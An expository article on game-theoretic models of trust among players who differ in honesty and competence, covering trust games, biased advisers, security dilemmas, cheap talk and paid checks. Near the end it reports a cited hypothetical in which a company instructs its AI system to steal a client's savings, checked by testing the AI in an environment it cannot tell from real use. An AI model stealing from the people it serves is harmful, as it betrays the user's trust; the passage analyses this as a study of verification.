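# Game-theoretic models of trust and coordination among decision makers who differ in honesty and competence

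## Types, beliefs and the basic trust game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. One of its standard subjects is trust, including when it is worth depending on someone whose honesty or skill is uncertain and how both sides behave while the uncertainty lasts. In this literature, trust usually means choosing to depend on another person without checking first. Honesty means reporting what one knows and keeping one's word, even when lying would be to one's advantage. Competence means having accurate information or carrying out tasks successfully, and a person can have either quality without the other.

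A consulting engineer inspects a firm's ageing boiler and reports that the firm must replace it, at great expense. Nobody at the firm understands boilers. The engineer may be right, but she may also be bad at her job, or she may collect a commission from a boiler maker and recommend replacement whatever she finds. A second inspection would help, but it also costs money. The managers have to decide how far to rely on her report.

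### Bayesian games

The engineer knows who pays her and the managers do not. Game theorists call this a game of incomplete information, and for a long time they had no good way to analyse one. The managers' choice depends on what they believe about the engineer's interests, her report depends on what she thinks they believe, they should allow for that in turn, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi found a way to avoid this infinite regress, which he illustrated in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) with two competing sellers, each ignorant of the other's costs and finances.

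Harsanyi defined a player's type as everything the player privately knows, including its own payoffs and resources and its beliefs about the other players. He then supposed that chance picks everybody's type in a lottery before play starts. Each player learns only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery, called the prior. The same mathematics also describes chance drawing each player from a hypothetical population that contains the types in known proportions. Either way, the players now know the rules completely but have not seen every move that chance made, much as card players have not seen each other's hands, so the ordinary tools of game theory apply.

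A Bayesian game, then, consists of the players, a set of possible types for each, a prior over the combinations of types, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs that depend on everybody's actions and types. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each type. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no type of any player gains by departing from the action its strategy assigns to it, given its beliefs about the others. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* states the condition type by type. Leaving out any facts that no player knows, it reads as follows for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ:

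E[ uᵢ(σᵢ(tᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t) | tᵢ ] ≥ E[ uᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t) | tᵢ ]

Here uᵢ is the player's payoff, σᵢ its strategy, t the list of all players' types, and the subscript −i refers to the other players. E is an average over the other players' possible types, weighted by the probabilities that a player of type tᵢ assigns to them. When players move in turn, perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires them to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each move they see, and to choose their best action from every point onward. The assumption that everybody knows one shared prior is open to doubt, and Harsanyi himself later discussed games without one in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*.

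### The basic trust game

The simplest game of trust has two players and two decisions. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, credits it to David Kreps, who introduced it in 1990 as a one-sided variation of the prisoner's dilemma. The version with the most convenient payoffs comes from Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*. A first mover decides whether to trust a partner. If she does not, both receive s. If she does, the partner either honours the trust, and both receive r, or exploits it, and the partner receives 1 and the first mover 0, where 0 < s < r < 1.

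If all players care only about these material payoffs, and all of them know it, the partner would exploit, because 1 is more than r. The first mover foresees this and refuses, so both get s instead of the larger payoff r.

Types change the result. Güth and colleagues add a term m to the partner's payoff from exploiting, to stand for motives such as an internalised norm. A partner for whom 1 + m is less than r prefers to honour trust, and a partner for whom it is more prefers to exploit. Nothing else about m affects conduct, so two types are enough: trustworthy and untrustworthy. Let q be the share of trustworthy partners in the population. The first mover knows q and cannot see which type she has met. Trusting brings her r with probability q and 0 otherwise, an average of qr. Refusing brings s for certain. So trusting pays when

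q > s/r

The ratio s/r is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of good conduct at which trusting is at least as good as refusing. If s = 0.3 and r = 0.6, the threshold is 0.5. If 60 percent of partners are trustworthy, trusting yields 0.36 on average, more than the 0.3 from refusing, so the first mover should trust. If 45 percent are, it yields 0.27 and she should refuse. In the resulting Bayesian equilibrium, trustworthy partners honour trust, untrustworthy partners exploit it, and the first mover trusts if q is above 0.5 and refuses if it is below. No type can do better by changing strategy.

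Two features of this result also appear in much larger models. First, behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold. When q falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the population hardly changes, yet first movers stop trusting anyone, including the 49 percent who would have honoured their trust. Second, the refusal to trust greatly reduces the combined payoff. At q = 0.45, trusting would give the first mover 0.27 and the partner 0.82 on average, compared with 0.3 each without trust. The first mover still refuses, because the decision is hers and she carries all the risk.

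The threshold also depends on s, the first mover's payoff from refusing. A firm with a competent engineer on its own staff has a high s and should rely on an outside adviser only if the adviser is very likely to be trustworthy. A firm with no expertise has a low s, and at s = 0.1 it should accept an adviser drawn from a population in which only one in five is trustworthy. James reports an older form of the same rule by the sociologist James Coleman, which says to trust when the odds of good conduct, π/(1 − π), exceed the possible loss divided by the possible gain. In the example the loss is 0.3 (from s down to 0) and the gain is 0.3 (from s up to r), so the odds must be better than even. James objects that the game in these models ends when the first mover refuses, whereas an employer who mistrusts a worker can usually monitor the work instead.

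Competence adds one factor to the same rule. Suppose that a trustworthy partner tries to deliver but succeeds only with probability a, and that failure leaves the first mover with 0. Trusting is then better than refusing when q × a × r > s. With a = 0.9, the required share of trustworthy partners rises from 50 to about 56 percent. With a = 0.5, trusting would be no better than refusing even if every partner were trustworthy. Only the product of q and a matters here, so a given percentage drop in honesty hurts the first mover as much as the same percentage drop in skill. This equivalence no longer holds when the partner supplies information instead of a finished result.

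### The mistaken adviser and the biased adviser

In the boiler example, the state is A if the boiler needs replacing and B if a repair is enough, and the two states are equally likely. A good engineer identifies the state correctly 90 percent of the time.

Suppose first that the managers worry only about competence. With probability 0.7 the engineer is good, and with probability 0.3 she is guessing and is right half the time. Whichever report she gives, it is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, also represent expertise as a mixture of an informative and an uninformative signal, with the expert's ability t as the weight on the informative one. In their simplest example, an expert of ability t is right with probability (1 + t)/2. The good engineer has t = 0.8 and the guesser has t = 0, so average ability is 0.56,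 which again gives 0.78.

Now suppose that every engineer is competent but that, with probability 0.3, this one takes the commission and always says A. The engineer then reports A in 93 percent of cases where the boiler needs replacing (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) and in 37 percent of cases where it does not (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3). The two states are equally likely, so a report of A is right with probability 0.93/(0.93 + 0.37), about 72 percent. Only a good engineer reports B, and that report is right 90 percent of the time.

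Managers should discount all of the engineer's reports if she may be incompetent, but only the self-serving ones if she may be biased. The same calculation shows how they should revise their suspicion of her, which starts at 30 percent.

| | Engineer may be guessing | Engineer may be biased towards A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a report of A is right | 78% | 72% |
| Chance that a report of B is right | 78% | 90% |
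| Share of all reports that are right | 78% | 78% |
| Suspicion after a report of A | 30% | 46% |
| Suspicion after a report of B | 30% | 0% |
| Suspicion after A proves right | 19% | 32% |
| Suspicion after A proves wrong | 68% | 81% |

The overall share of correct reports is the same in both columns, so managers who kept only a tally of good and bad advice could not tell a population with some guessers from one with some cheats. They would have to sort the record by what the adviser recommended. Suppose they want to be at least 75 percent sure before they act on a report, and otherwise pay for a second inspection. If the risk is guessing, they have no reason to pay for one. If the risk is bias, they have a reason to do so whenever the engineer says "replace", but not when she says "repair".

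One formula covers both cases. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) describe a listener who hears how a source claims to produce its reports, σ, but suspects that it may use a different process, ρ. The listener applies Bayes' rule to the mixture τσ + (1 − τ)ρ. Noor and Yang call the weight τ "trust", so in their paper the word means a degree of belief in the source's account of itself, not an act of dependence. In the boiler example τ is 0.7 throughout, and only ρ differs. For the guesser, ρ is a coin toss. For the biased engineer, it is a machine that always prints A, which is Noor and Yang's own example of a strategic sender. They also treat honest garbling, where a flaw in the process accidentally turns one report into the other. A 30 percent chance that the engineer is guessing has the same effect on the reports as a secretary who types a good engineer's letter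 wrong 15 percent of the time.

In their model, a report changes what the listener thinks of the source as well as what she thinks of the boiler. Trust in the source rises when the report was more likely under the claimed process than under the suspected one, and falls when it was less likely. They give the example of a text message from a sibling's number that asks for money. The message is probably real if the sibling texts all the time, but a scam becomes a better explanation if the sibling nearly always phones, even though in both cases the sibling would ask only when in need. The biased column of the table works the same way. A good engineer says A half the time and a biased one always says it, so hearing A raises suspicion of bias from 30 to 46 percent. If A proves right, suspicion falls back only to 32 percent.

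Honest engineers' mistakes also make dishonest engineers harder to detect. If honest engineers never erred, a single needless replacement would prove that an engineer was dishonest. Because they err 10 percent of the time, one such replacement raises the probability of dishonesty only to 81 percent. If they erred 30 percent of the time, the probability would be about 59 percent. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) studies this mechanism in financial markets. It extends *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), a model of whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain, to advisers whose private information is noisy. In the extended model, opportunists can mislead the market repeatedly without ever being fully exposed.

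The word "reputation" also has different meanings in different models. In Sobel's model and in Benabou and Laroque's, it concerns an adviser's motives. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's, it concerns the accuracy of the expert's information. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) likewise defines an adviser's reputation as a belief about the quality of her assessments, not about her honesty.

### Four types of player

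Four types of player recur in this literature, usually two at a time. A wise player gains from cooperation, judges the mix of types correctly and cooperates when the odds justify it. A naive player takes other people's words or goodwill at face value. A defensive player would like to cooperate but gives great weight to being exploited or blamed. A self-interested player exploits trust whenever that pays. In the trust game, these types differ in their payoffs, their beliefs and the weight they put on losses.

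The naive player differs from the wise one only in beliefs. She acts as though q were 1 or, in Noor and Yang's terms, as though τ were 1. A naive manager would treat the engineer's "replace" as 90 percent reliable when the risk of bias makes it 72 percent reliable. He would judge "repair" correctly, so his naivety hurts him only where someone has an interest in misleading him. A modeller who includes a naive player has to give her a mistaken prior or fix her behaviour by assumption, because players in an ordinary Bayesian equilibrium reason correctly about one another.

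The defensive player can have perfectly accurate beliefs. Suppose that being exploited costs her an extra d, for the humiliation or for the blame that her superiors will lay on her, so that misplaced trust brings −d instead of 0. She trusts when qr − (1 − q)d > s, which means

q > (s + d)/(r + d)

With s = 0.3, r = 0.6 and d = 0.3, her threshold is 0.67, and she turns away partners whom a wise player would trust on the same information. James attributes a general version of this condition to Snijders and Keren, who used it to include the regret of the person who trusts wrongly and the guilt of the person who exploits. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* describes some evidence for the extra weight, from experiments in which Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser compared a gamble against chance with the same gamble against a human partner. People demanded better odds from the human,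 with a gap of 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil, and 30 to 40 percent in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. The rise from 0.5 to 0.67 in the example is within the lower range.

The self-interested player feels no internal penalty for exploiting a partner, so m is zero. With the payoffs above and 60 percent of partners trustworthy, the four players behave as follows.

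| Type | Payoff from exploiting a partner's trust | Belief about the share of trustworthy partners | Extra loss if exploited | As first mover | As partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Below r | 60% (correct) | None | Trusts | Honours |
| Naive | Below r | 100% | None | Trusts | Honours |
| Defensive | Below r | 60% (correct) | 0.3 | Refuses | Honours |
| Self-interested | 1 | 60% (correct) | None | Trusts | Exploits |

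As first movers, the wise and the self-interested player act identically, because both compare q with s/r. Their behavior differs only when someone else depends on them. The wise and the naive player also act alike when q is 60 percent, and differ only when q drops below one half.

The table omits competence because players of any of the four types can be competent or incompetent. A self-interested engineer, for example, can be excellent at boilers. A wise engineer is by definition right about the mix of people she faces, but she can still be wrong about boilers.

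The labels describe roles in a model, not whole persons. In the game of Güth and colleagues, each player is equally likely to be first mover or partner. A player's inclination to honour trust matters only when she is the partner, and her ability to read other people matters only when she moves first. For example, the engineer who cheats the firm over its boiler may be naive when she hires an accountant.

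Researchers use several methods to study different questions about these situations. A theorist can use an equilibrium model to work out exactly what follows from given payoffs and beliefs, and how a change in q or in the cost of checking alters conduct, but not whether real people hold those beliefs. Simulations in which types multiply or die out according to their success help explain where a mix of types might come from, although the result depends on the growth rules the programmer chose. In laboratory experiments, the best known of which is the trust game of Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, the experimenter sets the payoffs and watches real people choose, usually for small sums and among strangers. Field studies involve professionals and real stakes, but the investigator seldom knows whether a bad recommendation came from a dishonest expert or an honest one who made a mistake.

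## A joint project with all four types

In the trust game, only the first mover can be exploited, but in many joint ventures both sides run that risk at once. Two firms planning a shared product, for example, may each have to commit staff and money before knowing whether the other will. The game below puts all four types of player in that position. It is an illustrative example with round numbers and does not come from the literature.

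Two partners each know only their own type, and each either commits to the project or holds back. If both commit, each gains 4. A player who holds back gets 0, except that a self-interested player gains 6 if the partner commits, for instance by selling the partner's half of the work. A wise or naive player who commits alone loses 6, and a defensive player who does so loses 16.

The self-interested player always holds back, since 6 is more than 4 and committing alone would bring him nothing. The naive player always commits. The choices of the wise and defensive players depend on p, the probability that the partner commits. Committing brings the wise player 4p − 6(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.6, his trust threshold. It brings the defensive player 4p − 16(1 − p), so his threshold is 0.8. In the basic trust game, the corresponding probability was the share of trustworthy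 people. Here it also depends on how many other wise and defensive players, who face the same decision, choose to commit.

### Three equilibria in one population

Suppose 40 percent of players are wise, 25 percent naive, 20 percent defensive and 15 percent self-interested. If everyone except the self-interested commits, a player's partner commits with probability 85 percent. That is above both thresholds, so the wise and the defensive are right to commit, and this is a Bayesian equilibrium. If the defensive hold back, that probability falls to 65 percent, which is high enough for the wise to commit but not the defensive, so this is also an equilibrium. If the wise also hold back, only the naive 25 percent commit, and nobody else has a reason to join them.

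| Who commits | Share who commit | Wise | Naive | Defensive | Self-interested | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the self-interested | 85% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Wise and naive | 65% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Naive only | 25% | 0 | −3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.65 |

The right-hand columns give average payoffs. Every type does best in the top row, the self-interested included, yet nothing in the payoffs or the shares determines which row the players will end up in. (Two more equilibria exist, in which some players of one type commit and others do not, so that exactly 60 or 80 percent commit. Neither is stable, because one extra committer would tip the rest of that type into committing too.)

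The best-known relative of this game is the security dilemma, in which two states that would both prefer peace may fight out of fear of each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, set out its standard form, with normal players and bad players who always attack. A normal player gets 1 if both sides are peaceful, −l if she is peaceful and the other side attacks, g (less than 1) if she attacks a peaceful opponent, and 0 if both attack. Peace is possible only if the probability μ that the opponent is bad satisfies

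μ ≤ 1 / (1 + l/(1 − g))

Dividing the wise player's payoffs by 4 gives l = 1.5 and g = 0, so the highest tolerable share of bad players is 0.4, which is 1 minus the 0.6 threshold. For the defensive player, l is 4 and the limit is 0.2. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that conflict between normal players is an equilibrium however low μ is. The same is true in the four-type game as long as the naive make up less than 60 percent of the population. Above that share, the wise would commit whatever the other types did.

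### How distrust spreads

If ten of the forty wise players in every hundred become self-interested, the population is 30 percent wise, 25 percent naive, 20 percent defensive and 25 percent self-interested. If everyone but the self-interested still committed, the rate of commitment would be 75 percent. The defensive players need 80 percent, so they withdraw, and the rate falls to 55 percent. The wise players need 60 percent, so they withdraw too, and only the naive still commit. This is the only equilibrium with these shares. Changing the motives of 10 percent of the population cuts the rate of commitment from 85 to 25 percent.

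Half of that change would have been enough to reach the threshold. When 20 percent of the population is self-interested, the rates in the two better equilibria are exactly 80 and 60 percent, and above 20 percent neither equilibrium exists. The exploiters also earn less, now averaging 1.5 each, down from 5.1 when they were 15 percent of a trusting population.

A population with many defensive players may be able to cooperate fully but not partially. If ten of the original forty wise players become defensive, the 85 percent equilibrium survives, but the middle one disappears because the wise and the naive now make up only 55 percent of the population.

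In this game, the collapse requires a fair number of exploiters. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) shows that very few can be enough when players differ from one another by small degrees. In its model, two governments decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each draws its private cost of building independently from a known distribution. An armed government gains μ (here a payoff, not a probability) if its opponent is unarmed, and an unarmed government loses d if its opponent is armed. A government whose cost is below μ builds regardless of what it expects its opponent to do. Any other government builds if its cost is at most (1 − p)μ + pd, where p is the probability that the opponent builds.

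Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, with d = 10 and μ = 0.4. Only 5 percent of governments would build regardless. But a 5 percent risk of facing an armed opponent makes all governments with costs up to 0.88 build, or 11 percent of the total. An 11 percent risk brings in everyone with costs up to 1.46, or 18 percent. Repeating the step gives 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 percent, and then everyone. In the only equilibrium, an arms race is certain, although every government would prefer that neither side built.

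Baliga and Sjöström give the condition for this as F(x)·d ≥ x for every possible cost x, where F(x) is the share of governments with costs of x or less, so each government would build if all those with lower costs did. The chain breaks if too few governments are near the margin at some point. In the example, if no government had a cost between 0.4 and 2, the 5 percent would not frighten any others into building. The four-type game has large gaps of this kind between its types, which is why it can absorb a 15 percent share of exploiters.

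### Paying to check

Suppose that under the second set of shares, where trust has collapsed, any player can pay c to learn her partner's type before she acts. Suppose also that two partners who recognise each other as not self-interested both commit. Without this second assumption, even two wise players who know each other's type could both hold back, each expecting the other to do so.

Suppose first that all partners who are not self-interested reliably commit to one another. A wise player who trusts blindly gets 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. If she checks, she avoids the self-interested and gets 3 − c, which is better when c is below 1.5. A defensive player who trusts blindly gets 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 16 = −1, so if she doesn't check, she holds back and gets 0. She therefore checks whenever c is below 3.

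| Cost of a check | Wise | Defensive | Naive player's payoff | Self-interested player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Check | Check | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | Trust blindly | Check | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Above 3 | Hold back | Hold back | −3.5 | 1.5 |

In the middle range, the wise can trust without checking only because the defensive also commit, and the defensive commit only because they can check. At c = 2.9, a defensive player gains just 0.1 from checking and committing. At c = 3.1 she stops doing both, the rate of commitment falls to 55 percent, and the wise withdraw too. This small rise in c cuts the wise player's payoff from 1.5 to 0 and the naive player's from 1.5 to −3.5, although neither of them was checking.

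The value of a check also depends on what the player would do without it. If a share s of partners are self-interested, a check saves a wise player 6s on average if she would otherwise trust, and gains her 4(1 − s) if she would otherwise hold back. The check is worth the smaller of these two amounts, which is greatest at her trust threshold, s = 0.4. A player who is already nearly sure whether her partner is self-interested gains little from a check.

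Lowering the cost of checks does not automatically restore trust once it has failed. When only the naive commit, a player who checks finds someone to work with only if her partner is naive, which happens a quarter of the time. Her expected payoff from checking is then 0.25 × 4 − c, so checking is worthwhile only when c is below 1. When c is between 1 and 3, cooperation and collapse are both equilibria. If the cost of a check falls from 4 to 2, a population that still cooperates can continue to, but one that has collapsed may stay collapsed. This assumes that a check reveals a partner's type. Partners may also behave better because they expect their actions to be checked, which is a separate effect.

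### Free messages

Talking would be easier than checking, but every type of player wants the partner to commit, so every type has a reason to say whatever will bring that about. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) proves that no message can carry information in its version of the security dilemma, where one side speaks and messages don't directly affect payoffs. If some message made the listener more peaceful, all senders would use it, including those who intend to attack, and the listener would learn nothing from it.

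Baliga and Sjöström reach the opposite result for a game in which both governments say either "dove" or "hawk" before deciding whether to build weapons. In their equilibrium, normal governments say "dove" sincerely. Very tough governments, which will arm in any case, also say "dove", to keep the opponent unarmed. Fairly tough governments say "hawk". If both say "dove", the normal ones stay unarmed. If both say "hawk", neither builds, because each knows the other is only fairly tough. If the messages differ, both build. Saying "hawk" leads to more arms races but ensures that a government is never caught unarmed. Fairly tough governments choose it because they dislike the risk of being caught unarmed more than normal governments do, and gain less than very tough ones from arming against a trusting opponent.

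The fairly tough governments identify themselves and so drop out of the group that says "dove". This leaves a gap in the distribution of costs, which stops the chain of fear. If governments that always arm are rare enough, talk reduces the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero. Talk does not expose the very tough governments. Baliga and Sjöström compare them to Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep.

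Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also study reassuring messages that the sender must give something up to send, but this part of their paper is less secure. They argue that a peaceful sender sends such a message only when she remembers the other group behaving badly. But a sender who remembers the other group behaving well thinks it more likely to be peaceful, so under the payoffs in their model she gains more from the same message and would send it too.

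Their point about publicity does not depend on that step. Suppose types persist across generations, and a peace offer and its outcome sometimes become public. A public record of peace on both sides proves that neither group is bad, since bad groups always fight, and peace can then last. After a public failure, later generations can settle into self-sustaining mutual distrust even when both groups are normal. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend private channels unless the public can be relied on to rally around a success. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a different kind of openness helps. When both sides can see that one of them has misread a peaceful act, normal players eventually recognise each other and make peace, but when misreadings stay private, normal players can become trapped in permanent conflict, even if misreadings are rare.

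### Costly acts and the order of moves

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), players signal through actions instead of words. Its central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks to cooperate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes the model in a form that makes the conditions for reassurance easy to work out.

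Two players choose twice between cooperating and defecting. In the second round, a benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while a hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other. Either type gets 0 if both players defect and −1 if the other player exploits them. First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by α, the size of the first round relative to the second. Suppose that the other player is benign with probability t, and that players cooperate in the second round only if both cooperated in the first.

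A hostile player who fakes cooperation in the first round gives up α whichever type she meets, and gains 2 in the second round if the other player is benign. Faking therefore does not pay when α is at least 2t. A benign player who cooperates in the first round gains α + 2 if the other is benign and loses α if not, so she is willing to cooperate when t(α + 2) is at least (1 − t)α. First-round cooperation thus separates the benign from the hostile when

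2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

for t below one half. At t = 1/3 the first round has to be between two thirds of the size of the second and twice its size. A suitable size exists for every t above zero, which is the basis of Kydd's claim that benign players can reassure each other however little trust they start with. The range becomes very narrow, however. At t = 0.1 it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25, and a player who misjudges t slightly will choose a first step that either convinces nobody or is too dangerous to take.

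Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for money as types the experimenters assigned. As the model predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. The proportion of cooperative first moves that came from benign players rose from under 60 percent at the lowest stakes to nearly 85 percent at the highest. But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicted. It implied that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. When t was one third, these pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes. A plausible explanation is that some subjects were defensive by temperament, whatever type they were assigned.

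A simpler approach, in the collapsed version of the four-type game, is to let one partner openly commit or hold back before the other responds. A defensive player who sees her partner commit runs no risk by following. A wise player who moves first can therefore expect 75 percent of partners to follow, which is above her threshold, so she commits. This population could not cooperate with simultaneous moves, but it now does so whenever a wise or naive player leads. Only a defensive first mover, who needs 80 percent, would still hold back.

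Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse this change for the security dilemma and add the possibility that the second player misreads a peaceful move as an attack, with probability π. The first player then risks a peaceful move if

μ ≤ 1 / (1 + l/(1 − π(1 + l)))

With l = 1.5 and g = 0.5, peace is possible with simultaneous moves only if at most 25 percent of opponents are bad. With sequential moves, the limit rises to 33 percent if π is 0.1, and below that limit mutual attack by normal players is no longer an equilibrium. If π is 0.3, the limit is only 14 percent. Going first therefore helps when others can read the move correctly, but does harm when they often misread it.

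### Slightly noisy information

None of this explains which equilibrium players reach when several remain. The theory of global games, which began with a 1993 paper by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, gives an answer for players who are slightly unsure of the payoffs themselves.

Suppose two wise players know each other's type but not the exact value θ of their project. Committing brings θ if the partner also commits and θ − 10 if she does not. Setting θ = 4 gives the payoffs above, 4 and −6. If both players knew θ exactly and it lay between 0 and 10, it would be an equilibrium for both to commit and also for both to hold back. Suppose instead that each sees θ with a tiny private error and has no strong prior opinion about it.

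A player who sees a value below 0 holds back. One who sees a value just above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that her partner has seen a lower value and will hold back. Committing would then bring her about −5 at best, so she holds back too. The same reasoning applies to successively higher values up to 5, where an even chance that the partner commits is just enough to make committing worthwhile. Above 10, committing is better whatever the partner does, and similar reasoning extends this choice down to 5. The only remaining equilibrium is for players to commit if they see more than 5. At θ = 4 both hold back, although each is almost certain that the project would benefit them both. The equilibrium selects the "risk-dominant" choice, which is the better one against a partner who is equally likely to commit or hold back.

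*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) applies this argument to two countries that are unsure whether a surprise attack would benefit them. In its games, cooperating is never the best choice regardless of what the other side does, so nothing stops doubt from spreading, and neither country ever cooperates. This holds even when both are certain that an attack would not benefit them and each is certain that the other knows it. The doubt then starts at a higher level, in what one country thinks the other believes about the first country's beliefs, and still spreads until neither cooperates.

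This result depends on details of the uncertainty that a modeller can rarely observe. Acharya and Ramsay point out that risk dominance decides the outcome only because Carlsson and van Damme gave both players symmetrical information. More generally, cooperation fails when a country thinks it sufficiently likely that the other's reading is lower than its own. With the wise player's payoffs, that probability must be more than 40 percent. Small symmetrical errors make it about 50 percent, so cooperation fails. In another of Acharya and Ramsay's examples, each side reads the state either correctly or one step too high. The probability then never exceeds about 34 percent, so cooperation is possible again with those payoffs.

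The errors also need to concern something the players have in common. Baliga and Sjöström cite Harsanyi's 1973 theorem that every equilibrium of a game with known payoffs survives when each player has a small, independent private uncertainty. According to their summary of work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, a unique equilibrium needs either strongly correlated types or large independent uncertainty. The four-type game has independent types in a few widely separated groups, so its three equilibria remain.

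The same distinction helps to explain why the two papers reach different conclusions about diplomacy. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments are uncertain about each other's preferences, and talk can almost eliminate arms races. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, they are uncertain about the military situation they share. Messages from one side then have no effect, and under some conditions messages from both sides have no effect either.

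### Players without a shared prior

All the calculations so far assume that players know and agree on the share of each type. People who have never met, or who have had different experiences of strangers, have no obvious reason to agree. Suppose that only 15 percent of players are self-interested, as in the first version of the game, but the wise and the defensive believe the figure is 25 percent, with correspondingly fewer wise players. They will then reason as they did in the version where commitment collapsed and hold back, even though the true mix would support 85 percent of players committing.

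*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without assuming that players share a prior. Players care about each other's payoffs to different degrees, and each player's degree of altruism is private. Each player has her own belief about the other's altruism, which may be wrong, and chooses her best action given that belief. Cooperation therefore depends on these beliefs and can occur even where altruism is weak on average.

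Hashidate shows that even when players share an accurate prior, the same payoffs can support both universal cooperation and universal defection if the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit. In the paper's numerical example, though, universal defection is fragile. If players expected 10 percent of others to cooperate, 14 percent would do so, and the share would keep rising to 100 percent. The bad equilibrium of the four-type game is less fragile, because a few extra committers would still leave the wise far short of 60 percent.

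Hashidate then considers players who doubt their own beliefs and guard against error by making them more pessimistic. Below a certain level of confidence, cooperation breaks down even if the original belief was correct and favourable. The numerical illustration is unconvincing because it uses payoffs in which temptation outweighs fear, together with a shortcut that Hashidate calls an approximation. Under the paper's exact rule for such payoffs, a player who expects less cooperation from others needs less altruism to cooperate, so pessimism should not make cooperation break down. The idea does work where fear is the stronger motive. In the middle equilibrium of the four-type game, a wise player who estimates that 65 percent will commit, but allows for an error of more than five percentage points, does not commit.

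Tao and Xu (2026) prove in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* that experience can correct wrong beliefs. Their players start with different priors about an unknown distribution of types, play repeatedly and update by Bayes' rule. Under conditions that also guarantee a unique equilibrium, play converges on the equilibrium that would hold if everybody knew the true distribution. But their players see everyone's actual type after each round and know one another's beliefs and attitudes to risk.

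Players in the four-type game see only whether their partners commit. Once trust has collapsed, only the naive commit, so 25 percent of partners do so whether the self-interested are 15 or 25 percent of the population. A wise player who wrongly believes the higher figure will therefore see exactly what she expects, however long she plays, and will not correct her mistake. Paid checks would reveal how many of the partners who held back were exploiters and how many were only cautious. But while the others hold back, a check costing more than 1 is not worth buying for a single project.

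## How the cost of checking changes conduct

In the joint project, a check revealed a partner's type, which the partner could not change. Many real checks reveal a choice the other side made, such as whether a builder used the materials listed on the invoice. Expecting a check can change that choice, and the choice affects whether checking is worth its cost.

### Checking what the other side will do

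*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which a company named Bobble offers to have its AI system manage Alice's $100,000 in savings. If the system manages the money honestly, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has instructed it to steal, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. If Alice declines the offer, both get nothing. Without checks, this is a version of the basic trust game. Bobble would steal if Alice accepted, so she would refuse.

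Suppose that Bobble shares part of the system's source code. Alice can pay a programmer 7 to run the system in an isolated test environment and learn what it will do. The system cannot distinguish the test from real use. If Alice checks, she trusts Bobble only if the system is honest.

Trust cannot last here if both sides behave predictably. If Alice always checked, Bobble would always be honest, and she would then save the 7 and trust blindly. If she always trusted blindly, Bobble would steal. In any equilibrium with trust, therefore, both sides vary their conduct at random, and a player will do that only if the options being mixed pay the same. Let q be the probability that Bobble cheats and s the probability that Alice checks. The rest of the time she trusts blindly. Her average payoffs are

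- from trusting blindly: 25(1 − q) − 100q
- from checking: 25(1 − q) − 7

Alice's average payoffs from checking and from trusting blindly are equal when 100q = 7, so Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time. Bobble gets 25 from honesty whether or not Alice checks, and 150(1 − s) on average from cheating. Bobble's two payoffs are equal when 1 − s = 25/150, so Alice trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and checks with probability 5/6. Her average payoff is 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, and Bobble's is 25. No one has to choose at random, because the same figures describe a market in which 7 percent of companies cheat and five clients in six check.

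If a check costs c, the cheating rate is c/100, and the checking rate is still 5/6. Alice's payoff is 25(1 − c/100) − c = 25 − 1.25c, which is positive only when c is below 20.

| Cost of a check | Cheating rate | Checking rate | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |
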